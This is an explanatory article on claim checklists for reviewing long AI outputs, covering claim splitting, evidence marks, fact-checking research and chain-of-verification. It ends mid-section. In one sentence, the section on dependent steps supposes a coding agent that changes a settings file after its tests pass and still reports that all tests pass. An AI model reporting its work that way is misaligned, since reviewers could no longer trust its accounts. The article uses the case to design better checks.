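# Claim checklists for reviewing long AI outputs

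## What a claim checklist is and how it differs from a summary or a critique

A claim checklist is a review aid for long AI-generated texts. It breaks a report, proof or plan into single statements and marks each one as verified, unverified or disputed, with the evidence next to it. It is for experts who must approve or reject such a text but don't have time to check it fully.

Checking every fact in an AI answer can take much longer than reading it. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, broke biographies written by ChatGPT into separate facts and counted about 35 in an average answer of 155 words. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), who built *FEVER*, a large collection of fact-checked statements, advised their annotators to spend at most two to three minutes on each. At that limit, 35 facts take 70 to 105 minutes to check, while most people read 155 words in under a minute.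 The FEVER statements were also easy cases, since they ran to about nine words and annotators mostly needed only the opening sections of Wikipedia articles. Checking one line of a proof or one cost estimate in an engineering plan can take far longer.

An expert who cannot check everything can use two older substitutes. A neutral summary shortens the text without judging it. A free-form critique is prose in which a person or a model points out problems, without having to cover every claim.

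### One passage in three formats

Suppose that a city engineer has to approve an AI system's report on a pumping station. The station, the report and the city's files are all invented. One passage reads:

> The Harrow Lane station has three pumps, each able to move 300 litres of water a second. In the storm of November 2019 the inflow peaked at 540 litres a second, so two pumps could have handled it. All three pumps passed inspection in March 2026. Replacing the oldest pump now would cost less over ten years than repairing it.

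The third sentence is false because pump 3 failed that inspection. The documents don't show whether the fourth is true, because the city has kept its repair invoices but has no price for a new pump.

A neutral summary might run:

> Harrow Lane could handle a storm like the one in 2019 with two of its three pumps. All the pumps work, and replacing the oldest would be cheaper than repairing it.

The engineer now has the gist in ten seconds and no hint that anything is wrong. She is slightly worse off than before, because "in working order" leaves out the specific inspection and month mentioned in the original wording, which she could have looked up.

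A free-form critique might run:

> The sentence about the March inspection is wrong. Pump 3 failed because of a worn bearing, so the station has two working pumps and no spare. It lacks the safety margin the report implies. The capacity figures look reasonable.

The critique is the only version that explains why the error matters. But it doesn't mention the cost of replacement, so the engineer cannot tell whether the critic checked that sentence and had no complaint or never got to it. "Look reasonable" is also unclear, because the critic may have opened the inflow log or may only have found the numbers plausible.

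A claim checklist for the same passage:

| | Claim or step | Mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The station has three pumps. | verified | Asset register |
| 2 | Each pump can move 300 litres a second. | verified | Flow tests, 2024 |
| 3 | Inflow peaked at 540 litres a second in the storm of November 2019. | verified | Inflow log |
| 4 | Two pumps could have handled that inflow. | verified | From 2 and 3: 2 × 300 = 600, more than 540 |
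| 5 | All three pumps passed inspection in March 2026. | disputed | Inspection report: pump 3 failed, worn bearing |
| 6 | Replacing the oldest pump now would cost less over ten years than repairing it. | unverified | Repair invoices on file; no price for a new pump |

The checklist shows the gap in the cost argument and the basis for each approval, but the engineer loses the connection between the rows. She has to work out for herself that, given row 5, the two pumps in row 4 are the only ones left. No row covers whether the 2019 storm is the right one to plan for, because the passage made no claim about it. The checklist is also longer than the passage, which matters for a tool meant to save time.

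### Claims, steps and marks

A *claim* is a statement small enough for a reviewer to judge true or false by itself. Research papers often use the terms "atomic claim" or "atomic fact", and Min and colleagues define an atomic fact as a short sentence conveying one piece of information. They chose a unit smaller than a sentence because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, and either verdict on such a sentence would be misleading. Splitting a text into claims or steps is called *decomposition*.

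Some sentences are hard to split into separate claims. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of a statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct rather than political disagreement. Splitting this statement would lose its assertion. Other sentences contain nothing to check, such as a chatbot's remark that the pigment in beetroot is like a superhero cape.

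A *step* is one inference, calculation or action in a chain, and its correctness may depend on earlier steps. Row 4 is a step. If the inflow log had shown 640 litres a second, row 3 would be disputed and so would row 4, even though the multiplication 2 × 300 would still be correct.

The *checker* is the model or program that examines a claim and proposes a mark, which the reviewer can overrule. *Verified* means that the evidence supports the claim, *unverified* that the evidence is insufficient, and *disputed* that the evidence counts against it. All three marks describe the evidence the checker had, so they can differ from the truth. Min and colleagues define support relative to a source that readers consider reliable, in their case Wikipedia. They examined 30 statements that annotators had labelled as unsupported and found one where Wikipedia itself was inconsistent and wrong.

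People most often confuse the labels "unverified" and "disputed". Thorne and colleagues discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian". A Wikipedia sentence calls her a Colombian singer, but a person can hold two citizenships, so they told annotators to answer that there was not enough information. A report that Canada had denied her citizenship would have justified marking the claim as disputed.

FActScore does not distinguish claims that a source contradicts from claims that it doesn't mention. Its "Not-supported" label covers a claim that a fighter became an American citizen in 2023, where Wikipedia gives 2020, and also a claim that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the film *Cleopatra*, which neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentions. Of the 30 statements that Min and colleagues examined, 13 were directly contradicted by a Wikipedia sentence. Another 7 failed when checked against the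 whole page, often only because the page lacked an expected fact.

Merging disputed and unverified claims does little harm to an average score, but it does more harm to a reviewer, whose next step depends on the difference. At Harrow Lane, the engineer checks the disputed claim against the inspection report, and if the report is as described, the text has to change. For the unverified claim, she asks a supplier for a price, and the claim may well prove true. She will strike out sound claims if she treats "unverified" as "wrong", and let false ones through if she treats it as "probably fine".

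There is less agreement on how to label a claim when good evidence points both ways. Song and colleagues call it inconclusive, as they do a claim with a part that no evidence addresses. Such conflicts may be rare in practice. Three annotators each judged the same 50 claims, and none of the claims was labeled inconclusive because of conflicting evidence. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a system that prepares claim checklists for peer reviewers of scientific papers, labels a claim "Questioned" when the evidence is evenly balanced and keeps "Unverified" as a separate label. This seems better for readers, because they learn that there is a disagreement to look into.

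### Where the idea comes from

The case for splitting a hard judgment into easier ones is older than language models. *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, 1975) tested the idea on 151 students. Half of them directly estimated quantities such as the pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. The other half estimated the parts (the population, the share who smoked, cigarettes per smoker per day and so on), from which the answer was calculated. The split estimates were significantly more accurate in 9 of 13 comparisons and worse in only one. On the tobacco question, 64% of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the split ones. The gains were largest where the students knew least.

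Nineteen years later, Armstrong narrowed the principle in *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994), which tested ten problems with 280 people. Splitting helped with very large, uncertain numbers and often made estimates worse otherwise. For the yearly number of car accidents, direct estimates were typically off by a factor of 93 and split estimates by less than 2. For the yearly number of Argentine immigrants, direct estimates were off by a factor of about 5 and split estimates by 47. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, splitting helps when the parts are easier to judge than the whole and their errors are not all in the same direction, since two 20% overestimates multiply into a 44% overestimate.

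Reviewing a text is quite different from guessing quantities. Armstrong's students could combine their estimates by arithmetic, but the engineer has to combine her six rows in her head. The two conditions still apply fairly well. If a checker relies on the same faulty document for ten rows, the ten marks provide little more evidence than one would.

The three marks come from research on whether one text implies another. In 2007, the organisers of a competition in that field added an optional task with the answers YES, NO and UNKNOWN. They explain on their Stanford NLP page that they did this because a statement that a text leaves open is different from one that the text shows to be false. They also invited participants to submit a justification for each answer, which is where the checklist's evidence column comes from. Voorhees (2008) reported in *Contradictions and Justifications* that contradictions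 made up only about 10% of the test cases and that systems had trouble detecting them accurately.

FEVER applied the scheme to automated fact-checking on a large scale. Annotators wrote 185,445 claims by extracting and altering information from Wikipedia. In a separate round, annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or not enough information, which correspond to verified, disputed and unverified. For the first two labels, they also had to record the sentences they used as evidence. When five annotators labelled the same claims, they did not always agree, scoring 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

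FActScore then applied claim-level checking to long AI answers. Annotators split biographies of 183 people into atomic facts and compared the relevant ones with Wikipedia. An answer's score is the share of its facts that were supported, and a model's score is the average over the questions it answered. The version of ChatGPT available at the time scored 58%, the older InstructGPT 42%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71%.

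Min and colleagues designed the score to rate models. It gives every fact equal weight, so a wrong birthplace lowers the score as much as an invented conviction, and it doesn't penalize omissions. Someone reading a single biography can infer from a score of 58% that it probably contains many errors, but can't tell where they are.

The list behind the score contains that information, and later work showed it to readers. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, for instance, argues that existing methods don't let users trace and validate each claim in a long medical answer. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, cite Armstrong's principle. They showed 160 participants two AI answers as lists of claims and asked which answer was better. Accuracy rose by about 5%, and each judgment took 18 seconds longer. They add that the format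 suits factual comparisons but not judgments of coherence, tone or style.

Readers of a long answer cannot verify everything in it, so *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranks the doubtful places by priority. The study also found that readers' doubts are not always about a single statement. For example, one participant noticed that a text described an object as observed in 1054 but "first detected" in 1968.

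FactReview is closest to the checklist in the pump example. For each claim in a paper, it gives the reviewer the passage, the evidence, a status and advice, such as a problem to raise or a question to ask the paper's authors.

### Four yardsticks

A good checklist should help an expert approve text with fewer errors in less time. This can be measured by the number of real errors found, false alarms, wrong claims accepted, and expert minutes spent.

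Catching false claims can conflict with avoiding false alarms. A checker that disputed all six Harrow Lane rows would catch the inspection error, but the engineer would waste her morning on five false alarms. If it verified all six, she would save that time but accept a false claim. Accepting an AI's output or mark when it is wrong is called *overreliance*. It needs to be measured separately because a busy reviewer may never check a claim that has a reassuring mark.

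Yue and colleagues report that, across 36 papers, reviewers using FactReview found 9.4 issues per paper, compared with 5.6 when working alone, and spent 74% less time. In a separate test on 300 papers, the system marked 6.8% of faulty claims as supported (the *false support rate*). It also failed to mark about 22% of sound claims as supported, and following up on each of these takes reviewers extra time.

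Some studies count how often people accept an AI's answers. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), 70% of the answers were correct, so appropriate reliance meant accepting about 70% of them. A rate far from that suggests people rely on the AI too much or too little, but a person could accept exactly 70% and still accept many wrong answers, so the study also measured accuracy and time.

Reviewers' trust is not one of the yardsticks, although researchers often report it and experts are unlikely to use a tool they distrust. *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial on cancer treatment advice, found that claim-level checks raised the share of clinicians who expressed trust from 26.9% to 66.5%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of the recommendations deserved trust, which trust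 ratings don't measure. Trust can also rise without good reason. In the experiment in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even randomly chosen ones.

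## Splitting a long output into claims or steps

The output must be split into claims before anyone can mark them, and a language model (the *splitter*) usually does this. A claim that the splitter leaves out gets no mark, and a claim that it rewords may get a mark that doesn't fit the original text.

The splitter picks out what is worth checking, breaks sentences into claims, restores the context each claim has lost, removes duplicates, and records where in the text each claim came from. Some systems restore the context before splitting the sentences.

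### One sentence through the five stages

Here is another sentence from the invented report on the Harrow Lane pumping station:

> After the 2011 flood, they gave this impressive station two new pumps and a diesel generator, which kept it running when the power failed in the storm of November 2019.

The sentence before it says that the city's water department took over Harrow Lane in 2009.

"Impressive" is an opinion, so the splitter drops the word and keeps the rest, which the city's records could confirm or refute.

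The remaining text makes four claims: the station got new pumps, it got a generator, it kept running when the power failed, and the generator was the reason. The last two are separate claims because they could get different marks. The pump log might show that the station never stopped, while the electricity company's records show that a second supply line kept it running.

Some words make sense only in their original context. "They" refers to the water department and "it" to Harrow Lane. "Which" could refer to the generator alone or to the pumps as well, but most readers would choose the generator alone because only a generator can replace lost power. Researchers use the term *decontextualization* for rewriting a claim so that it makes sense on its own.

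The report's summary also says the department installed a generator after the flood. One row can cover both sentences if it links to both, so the engineer can correct both if the claim is wrong. Every other row also needs a link to its source words. In the good split below, square brackets show what the splitter added.

| Good split | Bad split |
|---|---|
| [The water department] gave [Harrow Lane] two new pumps after the 2011 flood. | There was a flood. |
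| [The water department] gave [Harrow Lane] a diesel generator after the 2011 flood. | They gave it two new pumps. |
| [Harrow Lane] kept running when the power failed in the storm of November 2019. | The pumps were new. |
| The diesel generator kept [Harrow Lane] running when the power failed in the storm of November 2019. | The station is impressive. |
| | The station had power from the grid throughout the storm of November 2019. |

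The bad split has more rows but covers less. "There was a flood" is trivial, "They gave it two new pumps" doesn't identify the giver or the station, and "The pumps were new" repeats part of the row above it. Nobody can check whether the station is impressive. The last row contradicts the sentence, in which the power failed. The split also omits the generator, which the engineer may have to rely on in the next storm.

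### Choosing what to check

FActScore's biographies consisted almost entirely of facts, so its splitter could extract everything. Most reports also contain opinions, advice and examples. Song and colleagues therefore told VeriScore's splitter to extract only claims about a single event or state, with the details needed to identify it, and to skip opinions, hypotheticals, suggestions and instructions. SAFE, an earlier method that extracts everything, had produced four overlapping claims about one museum, starting with "Longwood House is a place". Three raters preferred VeriScore's lists to SAFE's in 93% of 360 judgments.

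The number of checkable claims varies widely by kind of text. VeriScore's splitter extracted about 3 claims per 100 sentences from stories and 231 per 100 from continuations of non-fiction books.

Being selective has a drawback. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) compared several splitters on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. They included Metropolitansky and Larson's own Claimify, and DnD, introduced in *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2025). Three annotators first labelled 6,490 sentences from the answers and found that 63% contained at least one factual claim.

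| Splitter | Sentences with facts from which it extracted a claim | Sentences without facts from which it extracted a claim | Extracted claims that follow from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 67.8% | 2.1% | 99.2% |
| Claimify | 93.9% | 11.7% | 99.0% |
| SAFE | 99.5% | 93.5% | 96.6% |
| DnD | 99.6% | 97.3% | 89.1% |

Claimify has the best balance, though its own designers ran the test and used a single set of answers. A missing claim is worse for a reviewer than a surplus one, because she can skip a pointless row in seconds but won't know about a fact that is missing from the list. VeriScore's omissions are therefore a more serious drawback in a checklist than in a score for comparing models. Surplus rows still add to the reviewer's work, and FactReview's lists already run to about 120 claims per paper.

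Leaving advice off the checklist is awkward when the text is a plan. An engineer has to decide whether to approve "The city should replace pump 3 first," even though it isn't true or false in the way an inspection result is. The checklist should list the reasons for the recommendation as claims and show the recommendation next to them for her to judge.

Claimify also drops sentences whose meaning is unclear even with the surrounding text. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence saying that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B. This could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the surrounding text says that A builds solar panels and B saves water on farms, readers would agree on the second reading, and Claimify rewrites the sentence to match. If the text only calls both companies environmental pioneers,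 Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear. It dropped between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences for this reason, depending on the language model it ran on.

Both filters improved Claimify's results. It scored 83.7 out of 100 on a measure of how well it covered checkable content and left out the rest. Removing the ambiguity stage lowered the score to 75.9, and removing the stage that selects checkable content lowered it to 54.4.

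It makes sense to leave ambiguous sentences out of an automatic score, because a wrong guess at the meaning leads to a verdict on a claim that isn't in the text. A reviewer should still see them. If careful readers can interpret a sentence in an engineering plan in two ways, somebody has to rewrite it, so the checklist needs a row marking its meaning as unclear.

Some sentences that lack context pass this filter. For example, the statement that unemployment fell in California has no ambiguous words, but nobody can check it without knowing the period. Metropolitansky and Larson decided against excluding all such sentences because so many texts lack dates.

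### Restoring context without adding new claims

Decontextualization adds back some of the information that splitting removes from a claim, and Wanner and colleagues show how this can undo the split. From a sentence calling Quentin Tarantino one of the most influential directors of 1930s cinema, a splitter extracts the claim "He was a director." Adding the context turns this into "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director." A checker would now reject the claim because of the date, even though Tarantino is a director.

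Decontextualization can even add details that weren't in the text. In one of their examples, a sentence about an actor's breakthrough in *Schindler's List* produced the claim "Liam Neeson, the actor from Northern Ireland, gained recognition in the mid-1990s." The original sentence didn't mention Northern Ireland, so a checker that disputed this detail would be disputing something the splitter added.

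Wanner and colleagues solve this by giving the checker both versions and telling it to use the longer one for context but judge only the small claim. They tested several combinations of splitting, context and checking on the same biographies, written by 12 language models. The average share of supported claims ranged from 33% with splitting alone to 61.5% when they added context before splitting and also showed it to the checker. Because the biographies didn't change, some of these scores must be far from the truth.

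*TriQua* (2026) splits each claim into a short base fact and qualifiers that hold the modifying details. Claimify's square brackets do something similar for human readers. They also show which words the splitter inferred, and those words are less reliable than the rest.

How much context a claim needs depends on what evidence the checker will find. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" seems complete, but a checker might find him opposing regulation of AI or healthcare and call the claim false. "The court helped secure Bush's presidency" looks incomplete, but "the court" could plausibly mean only one court, so the claim needs no more context.

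They therefore test whether the missing context would change the verdict. They write the fullest version of a claim, search for evidence on both the short and full versions, and compare the results. The short version fails if the verdicts differ, or if both versions pass but the evidence for the short one doesn't support the full one. For instance, if a text calls a political adviser named Miller the architect of an immigration policy, a search for "Miller has been described as an architect" might find a man who designs buildings. All four splitters failed this test on about one claim in five, so reviewers should be able to open the original passage from any row.

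Restoring context also creates duplicates. When Wanner and colleagues added context before splitting, two different sentences both yielded the claim that Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker. Even without added context, keeping only distinct and informative claims cut the average list from 43 to 24 claims per biography and lowered the average score by less than one point. But a filter like this must not merge claims that are merely similar. If one chapter gives the peak inflow as 540 litres a second and another gives 450, the engineer needs to see both.

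The last stage guards against rewording. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a splitter that copies claims word for word, so that the checker doesn't examine a version the splitter has silently corrected. Exact copies keep any unclear pronouns, so each checklist row should include both the original words and a rewritten claim that makes the pronouns clear.

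*EvoTrustRAG* (2026) instructs the splitter to preserve dates, quantities, names and negations, to add no facts, and to leave out hedges. Leaving out hedges is risky because it can change the claim. An engineer would plan differently for "Pump 3 will probably last until 2030" than for "Pump 3 will last until 2030."

Splitting an answer into claims seems to produce few outright misstatements. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the authors compared 410 claims with the 15 answers they came from and found one factual error and 13 claims that readers couldn't understand without the surrounding text. Those were encyclopedia-style answers, however, and sentences that build an argument are harder to split.

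### When splitting helps a checker and when it hurts

Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether splitting a long passage into small claims makes checkers more accurate, even though small claims should be easier to check. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2025) set out to explain why the results differed.

The experiments used four collections of texts that people had already labelled. WiCE supplied 382 statements from Wikipedia, and ClaimDecomp supplied 400 political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. FELM and BingChat supplied longer chatbot answers, 184 from ChatGPT and 396 from Bing Chat respectively. A checker first judged each text as a whole. Then one of three splitters (VeriScore's, FActScore's or the one built for WiCE) divided the text into claims. The checker scored each claim against search results, and a formula combined the scores into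 a verdict on the text. The checkers, from weakest to strongest, were AlignScore, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini.

The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a checker's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported ones. Guessing would score 50%.

| Texts | Checker | Unsplit | VeriScore split | WiCE split | FActScore split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
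| WiCE | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ClaimDecomp | AlignScore | 51.4 | 53.9 | 55.2 | 56.5 |
| ClaimDecomp | MiniCheck | 59.5 | 59.3 | 59.2 | 56.7 |
| ClaimDecomp | GPT-4o-mini | 58.4 | 59.4 | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| FELM | AlignScore | 50.9 | 56.1 | 51.0 | 54.5 |
| FELM | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| FELM | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |
| BingChat | AlignScore | 50.2 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 53.0 |
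| BingChat | MiniCheck | 52.2 | 56.9 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| BingChat | GPT-4o-mini | 54.6 | 54.2 | 55.9 | 49.6 |

Splitting outputs into claims made AlignScore more accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons, but its accuracy was close to chance before splitting and stayed below 57% afterward. Splitting helped the two stronger checkers in only 6 of 21 comparisons. FActScore's splitter, which produces the most claims, lowered the stronger checkers' accuracy every time.

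Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off in which splitting makes the checker more accurate on each piece but adds errors from the splitting and searching. Let *A*(*k*) be a checker's accuracy on a text of complexity *k*, and let *e* be the chance that a search returns misleading evidence. Without splitting, the expected accuracy is *A*(whole text) × (1 − *e*). With splitting, it is *A*(single claim) × (1 − *E*), where *E* is larger than *e* because it combines the splitter's errors with those of the separate searches.

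Suppose *e* is 5% and *E* is 15%. If a weak checker is right 60% of the time on whole texts and 80% on single claims, splitting raises its overall accuracy from 57% to 68%. If a strong checker is right 85% of the time on whole texts and 90% on single claims, splitting lowers its overall accuracy from about 81% to 77%. These figures are invented, and Hu and colleagues didn't measure *E* directly.

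They tested the explanation by varying text length. When they joined the WiCE statements to the sentences before them, MiniCheck's accuracy on unsplit texts fell from 80.0% to 55.5%, and splitting now helped, but by at most one point. In another test, they built 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences from BingChat and had GPT-4o divide each into a fixed number of claims. They measured the results with F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Single sentences scored 0.94 whole and 0.85 when split into nine claims. Nine-sentence texts scored 0.62 whole, 0.73 when split into six claims, and 0.62 when split into nine.

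To find out what goes wrong in the splitting itself, they examined cases where a checker had judged the whole text correctly and the split text incorrectly. They sorted the splitting errors into four types:

- *Omission.* One text said that France had cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistanis and deported 118 people because of Imran Khan's criticism of President Macron. The claims kept the numbers and lost the reason. In another case, the statement that other countries had proved the US drug regulator wrong about hydroxychloroquine became "Other countries have proved something."
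- *Ambiguity.* A sentence about Robert Koch's discovery of the tuberculosis bacterium became several claims about "the bacterium", with no indication of which one.
- *Over-decomposition.* The splitter produces redundant or trivial claims, such as a chatbot's "I am an AI language model."
- *Alteration.* A text falsely said that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal had founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The splitter wrote that they had not.

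Alteration is the most dangerous of these for a reviewer, because she would mark all the claims about Marcos and Rizal as verified and leave the false sentence in the text. Links to the source words would let her notice the reversal.

FActScore's splitter mostly erred by splitting text too finely, while VeriScore's tended to omit context. To correct such errors, Hu and colleagues gave a model the list of error types and had it review and revise each split, with the option of leaving a simple text whole. With these revisions, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on FELM using FActScore's splitter rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above its accuracy on unsplit texts.

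The study measured verdicts on whole texts, whereas a checklist shows the verdict on each claim. A reviewer needs to know where an error is, so splitting can be worthwhile even if it makes the checker somewhat less accurate. The results are still a reason not to split as finely as possible, especially now that checkers are much stronger than they were in 2024.

### How small a claim should be

There is no natural smallest claim. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into one claim per state, and then into even smaller claims such as "California exists."

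One option is to fit the size of each claim to the checker. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) found that each checker was most confident with a particular number of facts per claim. With retrieved evidence, a checker based on Llama 3 did best with single facts, and one based on T5 did best with four facts together.

They then trained a small program to decide whether to split each claim further, and rewarded it whenever the checker's confidence rose. They call this *dynamic decomposition*. On a scale from 0 to 1, it raised confidence by 0.07 on average and accuracy by 0.12, but the accuracy gain came from texts by PerplexityAI. On ChatGPT's texts, which were harder to check, confidence rose with almost no overall gain in accuracy. On the largest ChatGPT claims, checked with retrieved evidence, accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.81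 to 0.89 for the older methods. A checker that becomes more confident but not more accurate is a bad basis for a checklist, since reviewers may well trust its confidence.

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, found another problem with dynamic decomposition. It averaged only 1.7 claims per text in their tests, and the checker then caught just 8% of the unsupported Bing Chat answers. With their own splitter, the checker caught 50%. That splitter averaged 8.1 claims per text, compared with 22.9 for FActScore's. They had rewarded it for the quality of its claims as well as for correct verdicts. When they rewarded a splitter only for correct verdicts, it made larger claims and did worse on unfamiliar texts. Their splitter also had to name the causal, temporal and other relations in a sentence before splitting it, which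 should prevent omissions like the one in the visa example.

For a list that people will read, the most useful rule is probably the one in *EvoTrustRAG*, which is to split a joint statement when its parts could get different labels. Harrow Lane's pumps and generator need separate rows because the station might have received one and not the other. The statement that North America, Europe and Asia together surround the Arctic Ocean should stay whole, because splitting it would produce the false claim that Europe surrounds the ocean.

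### Steps that depend on one another

In a calculation, a proof or an AI agent's record of its actions, a step can be correct in itself and still lead to a false result. Suppose that the Harrow Lane report argues that the generator's fuel would last through a 12-hour power cut:

| | Step | Rests on | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two pumps at 150 kilowatts each draw 300 kilowatts. | Equipment data | verified |
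| 2 | Over 12 hours they use 300 × 12 = 3,000 kilowatt-hours. | Step 1 | disputed: the product is 3,600 |
| 3 | The generator gets 4 kilowatt-hours from a litre of diesel, so it needs 750 litres. | Step 2, equipment data | verified if step 2 is right |
| 4 | The city keeps the 1,000-litre tank 80% full, so 800 litres are available. | Tank records | verified |
| 5 | 750 is less than 800, so the fuel would last. | Steps 3 and 4 | verified if step 2 is right |

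A checker that looked only at step 5 would verify it, because 750 is less than 800. With the correct product, the generator needs 900 litres, so the tank would run dry after 10 hours and 40 minutes.

Disputing everything after step 2 would also be wrong. Step 4 doesn't depend on step 2, and even step 5 could have been correct despite the error, since a full tank of 1,000 litres would have been enough. Steps 3 and 5 therefore need a conditional mark, which shows that the reasoning holds if an earlier step does. Once somebody corrects step 2, the checker can recheck steps 3 and 5 and give each a final mark.

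Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, call the mistake in step 2 a *native error* and those in steps 3 and 5 *accumulation errors*. They write that earlier work had dealt with accumulation errors only by discarding every step after the first mistake.

Their method first finds each step's *premises*, the smallest set of earlier steps a checker needs to verify it. The result is a *dependency graph*, in which each step is a point and arrows run to it from its premises. The arrows never form a loop, because a step can depend only on earlier ones. In the fuel calculation, arrows run from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from both 3 and 4 to 5.

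The checker then examines each step's mathematics in isolation and its logic against only its premises. A program then follows the links between steps and their premises to find sound steps that rest on faulty ones. This raised accuracy in identifying errors by 6 to 16 percentage points compared with showing the checker the whole solution so far.

The graph is only as accurate as the list of premises. Mukherjee and colleagues report that GPT-4o found 94% of the premises in school word problems, and 86% of the premises it named were right. For competition problems, the figures were 90% and 69%. An extra premise mostly adds clutter, but a missing one can leave the checker unable to verify a sound step. In a checklist, a missing premise could also remove the link that should have made a later mark conditional on an earlier one.

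*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) uses GPT-5 to build a similar structure and counts the original question as step 0. Adding the question is useful because a solution can go wrong by misreading the task.

Proofs and agents' records have complications that word problems lack. For example, a proof by contradiction begins with an assumption the author intends to disprove. A checker that treated this assumption as an ordinary claim would dispute a valid proof, so each step must be listed with the assumptions it depends on.

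With agents, the order of events also matters. Suppose a coding agent runs a program's tests, which all pass, then changes a settings file and reports that all tests pass. The test log supports that claim only for the version of the program before the change. The graph needs to link the test result to the files as they were when the tests ran, and the mark should lapse when any of those files changes.

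### Showing the steps to people

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better display of the steps helps people find errors. They analysed results from 125 students at two US universities, each of whom judged ten solutions to school maths problems in one of four formats. One format was ordinary step-by-step text. The other three were interactive and showed the solution as text with colours and navigation buttons, as lines resembling computer code, or as a graph with arrows between quantities. Students who called a solution wrong also had to say which step contained the error.

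| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats beat plain text by statistically significant margins on both accuracy measures. They didn't differ significantly from one another in how often students judged solutions correctly, so the study doesn't show that a graph is better than well-organised text. The differences in time between pairs of formats weren't significant either.

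Nine of the ten solutions that each student saw were wrong, so answering "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, more than any group achieved. Zhou and colleagues chose this mix to cover nine kinds of error without tiring the students. With only one correct solution per student, the study provides little evidence about false alarms. The share of wrong steps that students located is better evidence, because assuming every solution is wrong doesn't help them find the step with the error.

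Zhou and colleagues report the same test result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for judging solutions, locating errors and time. Three different measurements would hardly ever produce identical values, so at least two are probably copying mistakes. When they looked at each kind of error separately, they found no significant difference between the formats.

An expert reviewing an engineering plan faces a harder task than these students did. The problems were for schoolchildren, the solutions had four to seven steps, and the dataset's creators had inserted the errors. The interactive formats also added a summary of the problem, a two-panel layout and matching colours, any of which could have produced the gain. None of the formats marked steps as verified or disputed, so the students could not rely too much on such marks.

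## Having a model check each claim

Once the splitter has produced a list of claims, the checker examines them one at a time. The simplest method is to ask the model that wrote the text to check each claim, which requires no documents or second system. One would expect the model to repeat its own mistakes, but whether it does depends a good deal on whether it can see the original text while checking.

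### Chain-of-verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, proposed a method in which one model carries out four steps:

1. *Draft.* The model answers the user's question as usual.
2. *Plan.* It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the facts in it.
3. *Answer.* It answers those questions.
4. *Revise.* It compares the answers with the draft and writes a corrected version.

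One example is a request for politicians born in New York. The draft begins with Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. The model then generates a question about where each was born and answers Chicago, Queens and Boston. The final list keeps Trump and drops the other two.

The model received no new information between the draft and the correction. In tests with Llama 65B, an open model from Meta, only about 17% of the names the model listed were right, but it correctly answered about 70% of the questions about single names. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since a list can also be wrong because the model chose names poorly. Still, the gap explains how rechecking can help even when the model can't look anything up.

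The versions of the method differ mainly in what the prompt (the text the model receives as input) contains during the third step. In the *joint* version, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft still in the prompt. The *two-step* version uses one prompt with the draft to produce the questions, and a second prompt with only the questions to answer them. The *factored* version puts each question in its own prompt, so the answers can't influence one another either. For biographies, Dhuliawala and colleagues added a *factor+revise* version, which uses another prompt to check whether each answer conflicts with the draft.

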